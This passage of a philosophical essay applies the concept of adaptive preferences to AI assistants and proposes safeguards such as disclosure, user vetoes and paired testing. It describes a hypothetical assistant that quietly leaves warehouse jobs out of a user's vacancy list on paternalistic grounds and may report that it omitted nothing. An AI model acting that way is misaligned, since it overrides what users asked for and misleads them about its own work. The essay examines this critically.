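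Part of this difference is defensible. Sen and Nussbaum were looking for hidden deprivation, and the banker's son is not deprived. Khader's definition also requires a conflict with basic flourishing. But the lawyer may sleep five hours a night and have seen no friends since the spring, which arguably conflicts with basic flourishing more than anything in the nun's life does. Harm therefore can't fully explain why an observer would be concerned about the nun and not the lawyer.

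The test catches double standards, but an observer could pass it by interfering with everybody. It also works only if the comparison is fair. Comparing a woman who eats last in a poor household with a model on a strict diet would be unfair if the model can stop dieting and the woman can't get more food.

### What goes unseen without the concept

Defenders of the concept can reply that refusing to use it also harms people. In *Women and Cultural Universals* (1999), Nussbaum describes a conference at which an American economist praised a rural area of Orissa, in India, because the same values governed home and work there. For example, menstruating women could not enter the kitchen at home or the room where the looms were kept. A French anthropologist then regretted that smallpox vaccination had ended the worship of a goddess people had prayed to for protection from the disease. Nussbaum observes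 that respect for difference had led these progressive people to defend exclusion and early death.

Sen's figures on missing women support this reply without the anecdotes.

This reply is convincing about how to measure deprivation. Dorsey could rightly point out that we can object to smallpox, or to shutting women out of a workplace, without a theory of how preferences form. But we still need to explain why a lack of complaints doesn't show that all is well, and adaptation is often part of the explanation.

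Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, suggests a way to use the concept without insulting anyone. She distinguishes preferences that are an unreliable guide to a person's interests from those that are an unreliable guide to just policy, and argues that only the first kind are irrational. Suppose a city surveys its wheelchair users and few complain that they can't get on the buses, because they planned their lives around this long ago. The city should still buy buses with ramps, and it can do so without telling anyone they are wrong about how happy they are. Khader would probably think Begon still concedes too much, since Begon regards all adaptive preferences as nonautonomous.

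The concept of adaptive preferences is much safer to use when interpreting a survey than when answering an individual. A city that doubts survey answers can add ramps that people are free to ignore, but an assistant that doubts a user's preference has to decide what to do with that user's request.

### When an assistant applies the label

An assistant also needs some idea of a good life to suspect that a user is missing out on one. This idea comes from its training data and its developer, and neither represents humanity as a whole. Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, put questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models. The models' answers all resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country brought their answers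 closer to that country's values in 71–81% of countries and territories. Those models are now old, and answering a survey is different from giving advice, but an assistant with similar values might find the nun's obedience stranger than the lawyer's.

Fang and colleagues' results with disadvantaged users' profiles, and Born and colleagues' results with women's names, also suggest that errors would affect some groups more than others. Neither team tested whether assistants call anyone's preferences adaptive. Researchers could test that directly by sending an assistant the same message, such as "I'm happy with my life and don't want suggestions for changing it", from a wheelchair user, a nun, a banker and a lottery winner, and counting how often it made suggestions to each anyway.

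Scale makes such a bias worse. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) compares AI guidance with nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when an employer enrols everyone in a pension plan but lets them opt out. Koralus warns that if AI systems steer people this way at scale, "soft paternalism" could become a soft totalitarianism that invisibly shapes what everyone thinks. He also argues that it would interfere with how societies learn, which depends on many people trying different things and finding out what works.

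The word "totalitarianism" may be too strong. Koralus himself cites an analysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. But while a nudge may only rearrange a form, an assistant can also answer objections, remember what worked last time and carry out the choice itself. If it had a slight tendency to think that religious people need more options, no single user would notice much, but members of a whole religion might get different advice from everybody else.

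Users may also never learn that an assistant has labelled them. When an aid worker tells a village that its women have low expectations, the women can laugh, argue or stay away from the next meeting. Khader values this resistance because it shows what people would lose under a plan meant to help them, and she warns that planners miss this information if they don't recognise the resistance. An assistant that leaves the warehouse jobs out of a list of vacancies without saying so gives the worker nothing to resist. The worker may conclude that there aren't any, and the developer may take the lack of complaints as a sign that the list was good.

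### Safeguards and their weaknesses

Disclosure would remove some of this secrecy. If the assistant wrote, "I left out three warehouse jobs because I thought you might prefer better-paid work", the worker could ask for them back. The assistant should say what it changed but keep any diagnosis brief, because someone who has been rejected for years may not want to hear a machine's theory of how the rejections affected them. But an assistant can only disclose what it knows about itself. If its training has made it slightly less likely to mention certain jobs to certain people, it may sincerely report that it left nothing out.

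Users could also have a veto, like the worker's request to hear no more about other jobs. A veto has to hold even when the assistant doubts it, so it will sometimes protect a harmful preference. The hungry woman in Enoch's example would probably use hers to stop an assistant from mentioning that she should eat more. A controlling husband with his wife's phone could also use her veto, which is a reason to exempt basic safety information from it. People used to others deciding for them may be the least likely to use a veto, or to know that they have one.

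To give privileged preferences equal scrutiny, developers could test their models on pairs like the nun and the lawyer. If a model asked 30% of nuns whether they had really chosen their way of life, but only 5% of lawyers, the developer would need to explain the difference. But the people who choose the pairs are likely to be well-paid professionals, who may not think to test ambitions like their own. A developer could also equalize the rates by having the model question lawyers as often as nuns, which would be fair but would annoy users a great deal.

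Finally, affected groups could help decide what assistants say to people like them. Jaggar wanted such dialogue to be the main support for Nussbaum's list of capabilities. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* proposes to justify the capabilities through a version of discourse ethics, which bases moral norms on discussion among the people those norms affect. Deaf people could tell a developer when mentioning implants is useful and when it only repeats what they already hear often.

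Choosing who speaks for a group is difficult. Pirzadi women disagree about the veil, and deaf people about implants. Leaders sometimes benefit from the preferences they defend, and Jaggar reports a worry that organisations in poor countries may end up answering to the foreign funders they depend on. A developer that consulted only nuns would miss the women who left, so it should ask some of them too. It would then have to decide what its assistant should tell a novice when the two groups disagree.
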